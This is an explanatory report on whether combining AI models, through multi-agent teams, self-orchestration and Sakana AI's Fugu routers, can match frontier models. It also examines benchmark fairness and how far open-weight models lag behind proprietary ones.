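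### When dividing the work helps

A combined system can also split a task into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this helps, using 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The tests used agents, which are models that act in several steps and use tools. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent working alone.

Depending on the task, teams of agents did better or worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team under a central orchestrator. One agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third examined the effect on operations. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, which succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the best team and 17.0% for the worst.

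The steps of a planning task must be done in order. To make a wall from a type of stone, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent, and used much of its budget on messages between them. Averaged over all six task sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

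The researchers estimate that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but this is a rule of thumb, and their own data include exceptions. On a set of office tasks, one kind of team outperformed a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. On a set of command-line tasks, a centrally run team did worse than a single agent that succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the study is better evidence about dividing work than about mixing models. In a small extra test with 13 mixed teams, those with a central orchestrator averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

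Several weak models may together complete a long task that none could finish alone, but only if at least one of them can do each step. Gao and colleagues compared teams with single agents on individual problems and found that both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of them. They concluded that the hardest step usually decides the outcome, since an easy task does not need a team and a team fails if none of its members can do the hard step.

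### One model directing copies of itself

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) shows how much orchestration can add using only copies of a single model. One copy acts as the orchestrator and never attempts the problem. It can ask a fresh copy to try a particular approach, ask another to compare several attempts and write a better one, or propose a final answer. If it proposes an answer, another copy tries to refute it, and the work continues if the refutation succeeds.

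They tested three open-weight models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with three runs each. Gemma 4 31B rose from 42.7% with one direct answer to 60.7%, GPT-OSS-120B from 45.3% to 50.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 62.0% to 75.3%. On 50 programming-contest problems, Gemma 4 gained 14 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started at 98.7%, gained 0.6 points.

Across both benchmarks, ODSA cost 9 to 22 times as much per problem as one direct answer, so it is fairer to compare it with simpler methods given the same budget. ODSA scored 9.0 points higher on average than a single answer. Having the model read several of its own answers and write a new one gained 7.4 points, so most of the benefit was available without an orchestrator. Majority voting, which could be used only on the exam questions, gained 3.1 points there. With so few problems, ODSA's lead over the next-best method could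 easily be due to chance.

The experiment's most useful measure is conversion, which is how often a system returns a right answer when at least one of its candidates is right. If the final answer is always one of the candidates, then:

accuracy = coverage × conversion

For Gemma 4 on the exam questions, majority voting had a conversion of 53.1% and an accuracy of 44.7%, which implies that about 84% of questions had a right answer among the candidates. For ODSA, the implied share was only about 75%, but its conversion was 80.6%. ODSA scored 16 points higher than majority voting because it was much better at choosing the right answer when the candidates included one.

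These gains do not contradict Kim, Gu and colleagues' 45% threshold. The teams in their study had to divide a fixed computing budget, so every message between models left less of it for the task. ODSA, by contrast, used many times more computing power than its single-answer baseline. A government can therefore expect more from orchestration when it has computing power to spare than when it must divide a fixed amount among several models.

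### The frontier model can be combined too

The owner of a frontier model can use all of these methods too. ODSA's orchestrator needs no special training, only written instructions, and could direct copies of Fable 5 as easily as copies of Gemma. A combined system that matches one answer from a frontier model may still fall short of what that model can do with the same budget.

Suppose a weaker model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a frontier model has a 20% chance, and both have a perfect verifier. Five attempts give the weaker model a 23% chance, slightly better than one attempt by the frontier model. But five attempts give the frontier model a 67% chance.

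The same arithmetic provides a partial reply. After 100 attempts, the weaker model has reached 99.4% and the frontier model has almost no room to improve. If gains shrink as the base model gets better, weaker systems can catch up on any task they can sometimes solve.

Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of a team of agents over a single agent shrank with a newer model. On a set of basic programming tasks, a team built on an early ChatGPT model solved 68.2%, against 52.2% for a single agent. With the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 80.8% and 79.6%, so the gain fell from 16.0 points to 1.2. The newer single agent left less room for improvement, but that does not fully explain the smaller gain, because the older team eliminated about a third of the single agent's failures and the newer team only about 6%.

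Those tasks were easy, but Gao and colleagues found that teams still consistently beat single agents on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. In the ODSA experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the strongest of the three models on the exam questions, gained 13.3 points, far more than the weaker GPT-OSS-120B.

Larger tests also suggest that better models continue to benefit from bigger token budgets on hard tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had 5 to 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt at a task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, and could submit answers repeatedly. Performance on several benchmarks, including research-level mathematics,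 kept rising well beyond the usual limits. With large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. In some runs the models learned whether each submission was correct, which real users often cannot tell them, but the researchers also ran the main benchmarks without that help.

The gap therefore seems most likely to close on tasks that frontier models already do well and to persist on the hardest ones. How much this matters depends on what the country has lost. A ministry that used Fable 5 to draft documents, one answer at a time, needs a system that can match a single Fable 5 answer. A laboratory whose foreign rivals run hundreds of copies of the frontier model needs to match what those copies can do together.

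## What did Sakana AI's Fugu show?

Customers use Fugu as if it were a single model, sending a request to one address and receiving one answer. Sakana AI released two versions in June 2026. The everyday version, Fugu, picks one worker for each input. Fugu Ultra plans a job for several workers, which takes longer.

The workers Sakana AI named in June were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the June results are evidence only about pools of proprietary American models.

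### How Fugu chooses a worker

Fugu builds on *TRINITY*, a paper by Sakana AI's researchers that appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, TRINITY uses a small coordinator that calls models over several turns and assigns each one the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu leaves out the roles, so its orchestrator only selects a model, which then does the task.

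Fugu's orchestrator is a language model, used to score the workers rather than to write anything. A language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. Sakana AI added a small component that uses the hidden state to compute a score for each worker instead. Fugu can pass the request on as soon as it has these scores, so a reply takes about as long as one from a frontier model called directly, according to the company.

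To train the orchestrator, the company first collected questions with known answers, in subjects such as coding and mathematics, and ran every worker on each question several times. It then turned each worker's average success rate, r, into a target probability:

target for worker j = exp(rⱼ / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(rₖ / τ) over all workers k)

The number τ sets how strongly the targets favour the best worker. If three workers solve a question in 90%, 60% and 30% of their attempts, and τ is 0.3, their targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the orchestrator until its probabilities are close to these targets. Two workers that are almost equally good at a question get almost equal targets, so small chance differences between them have little effect on what the orchestrator learns.

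Single questions don't reveal whether a worker that is good at proposing a plan can also reliably edit files or react to an error message. In a second stage, Sakana AI therefore used whole programming jobs from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The orchestrator chose a worker at every turn, and the only feedback was whether the job succeeded in the end.

For this stage the company used an evolutionary search, which makes many slightly different copies of the orchestrator, runs each on whole jobs, and averages the most successful ones to start the next round. This avoids having to identify which turn caused a failure, which is hard in a long job. The search is practical because it changes only the orchestrator's scoring component and some of its internal scaling factors.

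Fugu picks one worker per input, but it can use several in one job because each turn is a new input. On a benchmark of command-line jobs, Sakana AI found that Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, using Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging.

### How Fugu Ultra plans a job

Fugu Ultra comes from another ICLR 2026 paper by Sakana AI's researchers, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. The Conductor is a language model that writes a plan for other models to carry out. In Fugu Ultra, a plan has up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask in ordinary words, the number of the model that should do it, and a list of the earlier steps whose results that model may see.

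This simple format covers most methods of combining models. A plan can send a problem to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve independently, then have Opus 4.8 compare their answers. It can send one worker the same question four times and use a fifth step to choose the best answer. It can also pass a draft from worker to worker for each to improve. The orchestrator can name itself as a worker too. When Sakana AI let a Fugu model read its own earlier output during development, the model could recognise that a first attempt had fallen short and plan a correction.

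The lists of visible results are meant to stop workers from copying one another. If every worker could see everything, the first to act would set the direction for the rest, and the others would add little. Sakana AI calls this "orchestration collapse". Within one plan, each worker sees only its own actions and the results on its list. When the user sends a follow-up request, the workers can see what the others did under the previous plan, so they don't have to find the same files again.

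Sakana AI trained the planner by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and making the successful ones more likely. The planner writes several plans for the same question, and the system runs them all. A plan scores 0 if the system cannot read it, 0.5 if the system can read it but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training then compares each plan with the others in its group:

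advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four plans score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the last less likely. If all four plans get the same score, for example because they all succeed, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the question.

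The score doesn't depend on how much computing power a plan uses, so training doesn't favor a one-step plan over a five-step plan if the five-step plan is even slightly more likely to succeed.

Another country could try to train its own orchestrator with these methods, since Sakana AI has published the formulas. It would need many tasks with checkable answers and enough access to the workers to run them on those tasks many times. *Fugu blends models task by task* reports that Sakana AI has not disclosed its datasets, its detailed recipes, or the orchestrators' architecture and size, so the country would have to work these out for itself. The design does not seem to depend on one particular starting model, however. Sakana AI trained a version of the orchestrator starting from the open-weight Gemma 4 and found that it performed as well as the existing one.

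### Building and debugging a server

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line jobs, requires setting up a server that hosts a Python package so that other computers can install it. In Sakana AI's account of how Fugu Ultra solved the task, the planner gave the building work to GPT-5.5, which set up a server and then successfully tested its own connection to the server.

The planner then had Opus 4.8 list every concrete risk in what GPT-5.5 had built. Opus 4.8 found three. GPT-5.5 had used a basic web server where the task called for software designed to host packages. It had also assembled the package by hand in a fragile way and had not dealt properly with the stripped-down operating system, so several commands would fail on that system. While following these up, Opus 4.8 found that the successful check had passed only because an old web server still running in the background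 had replied. With these findings, GPT-5.5 completed the job.

GPT-5.5 had tested its own work and got the desired result, so it might well have stopped there if it had been working alone. The second model helped by examining the test as well as the server.

Another case was a question from Humanity's Last Exam about a position in the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. Working separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro got a defence value wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. Another copy of Gemini then compared the two answers and combined their correct parts. A vote or a router would have failed, because neither original answer was right.

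Sakana AI picked these cases to illustrate strategies that worked, so they don't show how often checking helps or how often it leads a worker to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They also don't show whether the checker had to be a different model. A fresh copy of GPT-5.5 might have found the old server too, and in Meng and Zhang's ODSA, copies of a single model did this kind of checking.

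### Scores against its own workers

Sakana AI published June scores on eleven benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the highest score among the three named workers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs done through a command line | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
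| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder competitive programming | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many subjects | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
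| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading scientific charts | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| τ³ Banking | Conversations with bank customers | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding items hidden in long texts | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu Ultra beat the best worker on seven benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on three. Its three largest gains, of roughly four to five points, were all in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, it led by 0.2 points, or five questions out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 on its own scored higher than Fugu Ultra on both long-text benchmarks.

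Across all eleven benchmarks, Fugu Ultra scored an average of 1.5 points more than the best worker on each, a demanding comparison because the best worker differs between benchmarks. The best single worker overall was GPT-5.5, which Fugu Ultra beat by an average of 3.9 points. More than half of that 3.9-point advantage could therefore have come from knowing which worker is best at which kind of task. A ministry with a few well-defined uses could get that part of the advantage without an orchestrator, by testing each model on each use and choosing the best.

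### Did Sakana AI test the models in the same way?

Sakana AI measured Fugu's scores itself but took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. This matters most when a model has to use tools, because its score then depends partly on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and returns the results. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sakana AI ran Fugu in a deliberately minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent and compared its score with those the workers' developers had reported.

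The everyday version scored 59.0 on that benchmark, about ten points below Opus 4.8, even though it could have sent every turn to Opus 4.8. Perhaps it often chose the wrong worker, or perhaps Opus 4.8 would also score much lower in the minimal harness.

Gemini 3.1's scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest how much the harness could matter. In April, Sakana AI tested it in mini-SWE-agent and got 48.4. In June, the company used Google's own figure of 54.2. If Opus 4.8 also lost 5.8 points in mini-SWE-agent, everyday Fugu would trail it by 4.4 points instead of 10.2, and Fugu Ultra would lead it by 10.3 points instead of 4.5. The published comparison may therefore be unfair to Fugu Ultra. Running Opus 4.8 alone in mini-SWE-agent would show whether it is. Sakana AI tried this in April with the earlier Opus 4.6, but the runs timed out so often that it used Anthropic's figure instead.

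LiveCodeBench Pro is the cleanest of the eleven comparisons because Sakana AI ran all three workers itself. Fugu Ultra led by 2.4 points, while everyday Fugu scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is also a fairly good comparison. Sakana AI used a standard harness and took the workers' scores either from developers who had used the same harness or from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Fugu Ultra led by 3.9 points.

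The largest lead in the table, 4.7 points on LiveCodeBench, is the least convincing. In April, Opus 4.6 scored 92.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 92.1. In June, their successors scored 87.8 and 85.3. Fugu Ultra scored 93.2 in both months, so its lead over the next-best model grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points. Both developers' newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at the same problems, and Gemini 3.1 also fell by 1.8 points, so the change probably came from how the tests were run. Sakana AI took the June figures from the testing company Vals AI.

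For its own LiveCodeBench runs, Sakana AI also fixed a fault in the marking software that made some correct programs fail. It made a similar fix for SciCode by updating old software packages. Both fixes are reasonable, but they favour Fugu if the workers' published scores came from tests without these fixes.

In every row of the table, Fugu Ultra could also use more inference compute over five steps than any worker was given, even though Sakana AI set the workers to their maximum reasoning effort. Li and colleagues' results with Mixture-of-Agents suggest that one worker given several attempts might have closed much of the gap.

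### Was Fugu Ultra level with the restricted models?

Sakana AI compared Fugu with the higher of Fable 5's and Mythos Preview's scores wherever it had both. This made the comparison harder for Fugu than one against either model alone. Where only one model had a score, beating it doesn't show whether Fugu would beat the other model.

*Fugu blends models task by task* reports that both versions of Fugu outperformed Anthropic's restricted models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Fugu Ultra also outperformed them on CharXiv Reasoning and the cybersecurity benchmark CTI-Realm. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench Pro, the article reports only that Fugu Ultra beat the models then available, which did not include Fable 5 or Mythos Preview.

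Sakana AI's claim to be level therefore has good support on five benchmarks and much less on three. Some of the five are weak tests of a frontier model. On GPQA Diamond, every system in Sakana AI's table scored at least 92%, which left little room for a better model to stand out. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result is more impressive, since the tasks require long sequences of actions and the best single worker scored 78.2. But a country that wanted Fable 5 for large software projects would care most about SWE-Bench Pro, and the comparison there covers only models it could already buy.

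### Better workers or a better orchestrator?

The beta version of Fugu Ultra scored 54.2 on SWE-Bench Pro in April 2026, and the June version scored 73.7, a rise of 19.5 points. Over the same period, the best score among the single models that Sakana AI listed for comparison rose by 15.8 points, from 53.4 for Opus 4.6 to 69.2 for Opus 4.8.

These two rises are reasonably comparable because both Fugu scores came from mini-SWE-agent and both Opus scores came from Anthropic, though Anthropic may have changed its harness in between. At face value, the best single model improved about four-fifths as much as Fugu Ultra, and Fugu Ultra's lead over it grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points.

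The larger lead may have come from a better orchestrator, which Sakana AI was still improving, from new workers that complemented one another better than the old ones, or from both. Running the June orchestrator with the April workers would separate the two effects. Either way, most of Fugu's improvement between April and June came with better workers, so a country that kept the orchestrator but lost access to new workers would probably miss most of that improvement.

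Sakana AI's report also gives no scores for Fugu Ultra with one of its worker models removed. Those scores would show how much worse it performs when it "dynamically routes around" a provider that withdraws. Customers cannot measure this themselves, because Sakana AI lets them exclude models from everyday Fugu but not from Fugu Ultra, saying that Ultra's performance relies on the full set.

### The demonstrations

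Sakana AI also gave Fugu several longer tasks and compared it with the same three models under identical settings, with their names hidden. This avoids the problem of differing harnesses, but most of the demonstrations are too small to show much.

The most substantial test was AutoResearch, in which an AI agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, runs it, and keeps the change if the trained model gets better at predicting text. Sakana AI gave each system 123 experiments, which took about 14 hours on one chip, and ran the whole process three times. Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 ± 0.0019 bits per byte (lower is better), and the best single model averaged 0.9781 ± 0.0011, where ± shows the standard deviation over the three runs.

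The difference of 0.0007 is smaller than either standard deviation, so three runs each are too few to tell whether Fugu Ultra was better. Sakana AI also wrote that Fugu Ultra improved consistency. Its results varied less from run to run than those of one of the single models, but more than those of the other two.

In another test, each system wrote a program to work out the reading order of characters scattered across the page in classical Japanese letters. On 25 letters marked up by an expert, Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776, where 1 is a perfect match. The best single model's program scored 0.642, and everyday Fugu's scored 0.473. Fugu Ultra's lead is clearer here than in AutoResearch. However, the letter Sakana AI chose to illustrate the test makes the lead look far larger, with 0.80 for Fugu Ultra and about 0.24 for a competitor.

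Each system also had one attempt at writing a program to solve Rubik's cubes. The programs from Fugu, Fugu Ultra and one of the three single models solved all 300 test cubes. The other two models' programs crashed and solved none, though a second attempt might have fixed them. Fugu Ultra's program needed 19.72 moves on average, and the successful single model's needed 19.76.

Sakana AI acknowledges limits to two other demonstrations. It showed Fugu winning four games of blindfold chess, but said these were selected examples that do not indicate how often Fugu would win. Fugu Ultra also made an average return of 19.4% in a share-trading simulation, against less than 15% for the other models, but the simulation covered one company's shares over a single 50-week period.

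### Versions since June

Sakana AI updated Fugu Ultra in July. According to *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, newer workers helped raise its scores by up to 7.9 points, with particularly strong results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. The company said Fugu Ultra now beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without having Fable 5 in its pool. By then Fable 5 was back on sale, so customers comparing the two could buy either.

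The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* reported that the first version had a lukewarm reception, with critics complaining of high token use, slow replies and poor results. The first two complaints fit the design, since workers may have to wait for one another and the planner's training did not penalise long plans. The third is harder to assess because The Decoder does not say which tasks the critics tried. The user comments selected by Sakana AI are much more favourable. One software engineer said that Fugu Ultra found more than twenty problems in a code review where other tools found about three, though a long list is useful only if most of the problems are real.

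The company released Fugu Ultra v2 in September, along with Fugu Max, a cheaper system that uses the company's largest pool of models, many of them open-weight. It has also released a version for cybersecurity. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, came second on two and ranked lower on one. It summarised these results as better than or on a par with frontier models.

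The five benchmarks on which v2 led were not among the eleven from June, so they cannot be used to measure how much Fugu Ultra had improved. One of them, SWEFish, is an internal benchmark that Sakana AI based on its own programming work. It may be a good guide to what the company's engineers need, but a foreign government could not use it to check the result.

Fugu Max competes on cost. In Sakana AI's comparison with similarly priced models, it had the best score on six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond. On seven of ten benchmarks, it offered a better combination of price and score than any of the single models. For many public services, such as answering routine enquiries, that may be more useful than matching the world's most capable model.

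### Price and speed

Fugu Max costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Its output price is 40–60% lower than those of Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Fugu Ultra costs $5 and $30, with higher rates for inputs longer than 272,000 tokens. Sakana AI currently charges for everyday Fugu at the rate of the top model involved, however many models Fugu calls. From 5 January 2027, Sakana AI will charge fixed rates for it, starting at $5 and $25.

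The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens billed as well as the price per token. If Fugu Ultra needs twice as many billed tokens as a single model with the same rates, the customer pays twice as much. Sakana AI reports the tokens and cost of each request to the customer, so an organisation can measure what its own tasks cost. In June, The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* noted that the launch announcement did not address how much orchestration adds to token use and cost.

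Fugu also takes time to catch up with new frontier models. When a developer releases one to the public, Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating an updated Fugu before releasing it. In December 2026 the company was still selling version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra, which had a training cutoff of 28 August. Its planner therefore had not been trained with any worker released during the autumn, and the September scores do not show how it compares with models released later.

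## How close do open-weight models get when only they are combined?

Fugu's June results came from proprietary American models. A system built only from open-weight models and run on a country's own machines would be a much firmer basis for AI sovereignty, because a foreign government could not shut it off. But the best open-weight models are weaker than the best proprietary ones, so combining them would have to produce a larger improvement to reach the same performance.

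### How far behind are the best single models?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time between a proprietary model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Recent estimates range from about three to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the group found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or 7 points. The change is too small to show that the gap is widening, because the newer estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 7 to 11 points, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

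The gap between open-weight and frontier models can look different when measured in months than in points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, about eight points more than Kimi. A government choosing a model that week would have cared more about that difference than about the five-month lag.

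*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, the same as a proprietary model that was 3.4 months older. Fable 5 scored 60.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

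The more recent estimates cover particular skills. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August. For long jobs that require tools, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the lag at three to six months.

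### Why do the estimates differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can more easily tune a model for a test they have seen, and public questions are more likely to end up in its training data.

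How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to trail American models depended on the benchmarks used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private ones, it was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, while Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, had scored 60 in the earlier evaluation.

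CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5, and the US government has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. The separate analysis of private benchmarks also found a lag at least as long as the one CAISI found.

The measured lag also depends on how a study counts months. Suppose the first open-weight model to pass a certain score does so ten months after a proprietary model did, and also passes several higher scores. *How far behind are open models?* records a ten-month lag for the lowest of those scores, even though the new model is less than ten months behind the frontier. The analysis of Artificial Analysis's index compares each new model only with the first proprietary model to match its overall score, which gives a shorter lag.

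Even on the same benchmark, the set-up can change the gap. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix reported faults in real software projects. *Orchard* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, lists GLM-5.2 at 84.2 and Opus 4.8 at 88.6, a gap of 4.4 points. CAISI measured 75.3 and 87.1, a gap of 11.8 points. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token budgets. If so, CAISI's set-up lowered GLM-5.2's score much more than Opus 4.8's.

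CAISI's figures are probably the better guide for a country considering running GLM-5.2 itself, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, as the country would. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and Z.ai's suggested wording for mathematics questions. Without that wording, the scores were 5–10% lower.

All these estimates leave out models that developers have not released, so the full gap is larger. A country that only wants to replace a service it has lost needs to match a model that was on sale, but one worried about falling behind the United States in research or defence also has to consider the models that American companies use internally.

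### How many attempts would close the gap?

CAISI's method makes it possible to estimate what an eight-month lag means for one task. The method comes from exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's chance is 5%, GPT-5.5's is about 43%.

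Repeated sampling could make up this difference under ideal conditions. With independent attempts and a perfect verifier, DeepSeek V4 Pro would never need more than 15 attempts to match one by GPT-5.5. It would need four on the easier task and eleven on the harder one.

Real tasks are less favourable than the calculation assumes, because a model may fail the same task on every attempt and few tasks have a perfect verifier. Still, the calculation shows that combining models can close an eight-month lag on some tasks, and experiments are needed to find out which ones.

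### Early results with open-weight models

In 2024, a Mixture-of-Agents system that combined only open-weight models beat GPT-4o, then a frontier model, on AlpacaEval 2.0. But that benchmark scores chat answers by whether a judge model prefers them, and the preferred answer can be wrong. Li and colleagues beat the mixture by repeatedly sampling a single model. That model was also open-weight, so their result weakens the case for mixing models but not the case for using open weights.

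*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated sampling on software repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per task. With 250 attempts per task, it produced at least one correct solution for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used proprietary models, solved 43%.

The 56% is coverage, however, meaning the share of faults for which at least one of the 250 repairs passed the benchmark's own tests. An engineer fixing a new fault usually has no complete set of tests to identify a working repair. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, the researchers found that choosing answers by voting or with scoring models stopped improving the result long before coverage stopped rising. Stroebl and colleagues later found that weaker models produce more wrong programs that pass the tests, which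 is another reason to doubt that users could turn the full 56% into working repairs.

*The Avengers* (2025) combined ten open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards. Its system groups similar questions and records which models do best on each group. It matches each new question to a group, samples several answers from that group's best models, and chooses the final answer by vote. The system beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on most of 15 sets of tasks, with a particularly large lead in mathematics.

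*The Avengers* is good evidence that small models can together match a much larger one, but not that they can match the frontier. GPT-4.1 was a recent model but not a frontier one. It scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, while o3, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 147.3. That difference is larger than the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in May 2026. A single open-weight model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, also scores higher than GPT-4.1, at 142.2.

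### Experiments in 2026

Meng and Zhang recently tested ODSA, in which one copy of a model directs other copies, using only open-weight models. On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 62.0% alone and 75.3% with ODSA. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% on the full exam, but these results don't show that DeepSeek with ODSA beat it. DeepSeek scored higher than 49.8% even without ODSA, so the 50 questions were probably easier than the exam as a whole.

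Each pool in that experiment contained one model. In Marjanović and colleagues' more varied pools, which included the open-weight models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4, adding models usually lowered accuracy.

The results in *Orchard* can be compared with those of proprietary models from about the same time. *Orchard* starts with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. On its own, the model scored 61.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The best version in the paper scored 73.0. It makes several attempts at a repair, and a value model trained to predict whether an attempt will succeed ranks them and picks one.

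Reranking produced only part of the 11.6-point rise, which is the total from a series of improvements. Even with all of them, the system was 15.6 points below Opus 4.8 and 11.2 points below GLM-5.2 working alone. A country with enough computing power to run GLM-5.2 would therefore have done better to start with that stronger open-weight model than to improve the small one, though it could also apply reranking to GLM-5.2.

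The table sets these results beside the early ones.

| Work | Open-weight models used | Result | Proprietary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents (2024) | Six, writing answers in layers | Judge preferred its chat answers | Beat GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time |
| Large Language Monkeys (2024) | One, with 250 attempts per task | Coverage of 56%, up from 15.9% | Beat the best single-attempt system of the time, at 43% |
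| The Avengers (2025) | Ten small models, with routing and voting | Won on most of 15 sets of tasks | Beat GPT-4.1, which was already well behind the frontier |
| ODSA (2026) | Copies of one model, at 9–22 times the cost of one answer | Gained 4.7 to 18.0 points on exam questions | Measured against the same model alone |
| *Orchard* (2026) | One small model, with reranked attempts | Scored 73.0, up from 61.4 | Fell short of Opus 4.8, at 88.6 |

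Combined open-weight models beat a frontier model of the same date in two results, both from 2024, and both results depended on a generous measure of success. The 2026 experiments show that combining models can improve considerably on a single open-weight model, but they do not show a combination reaching the frontier.

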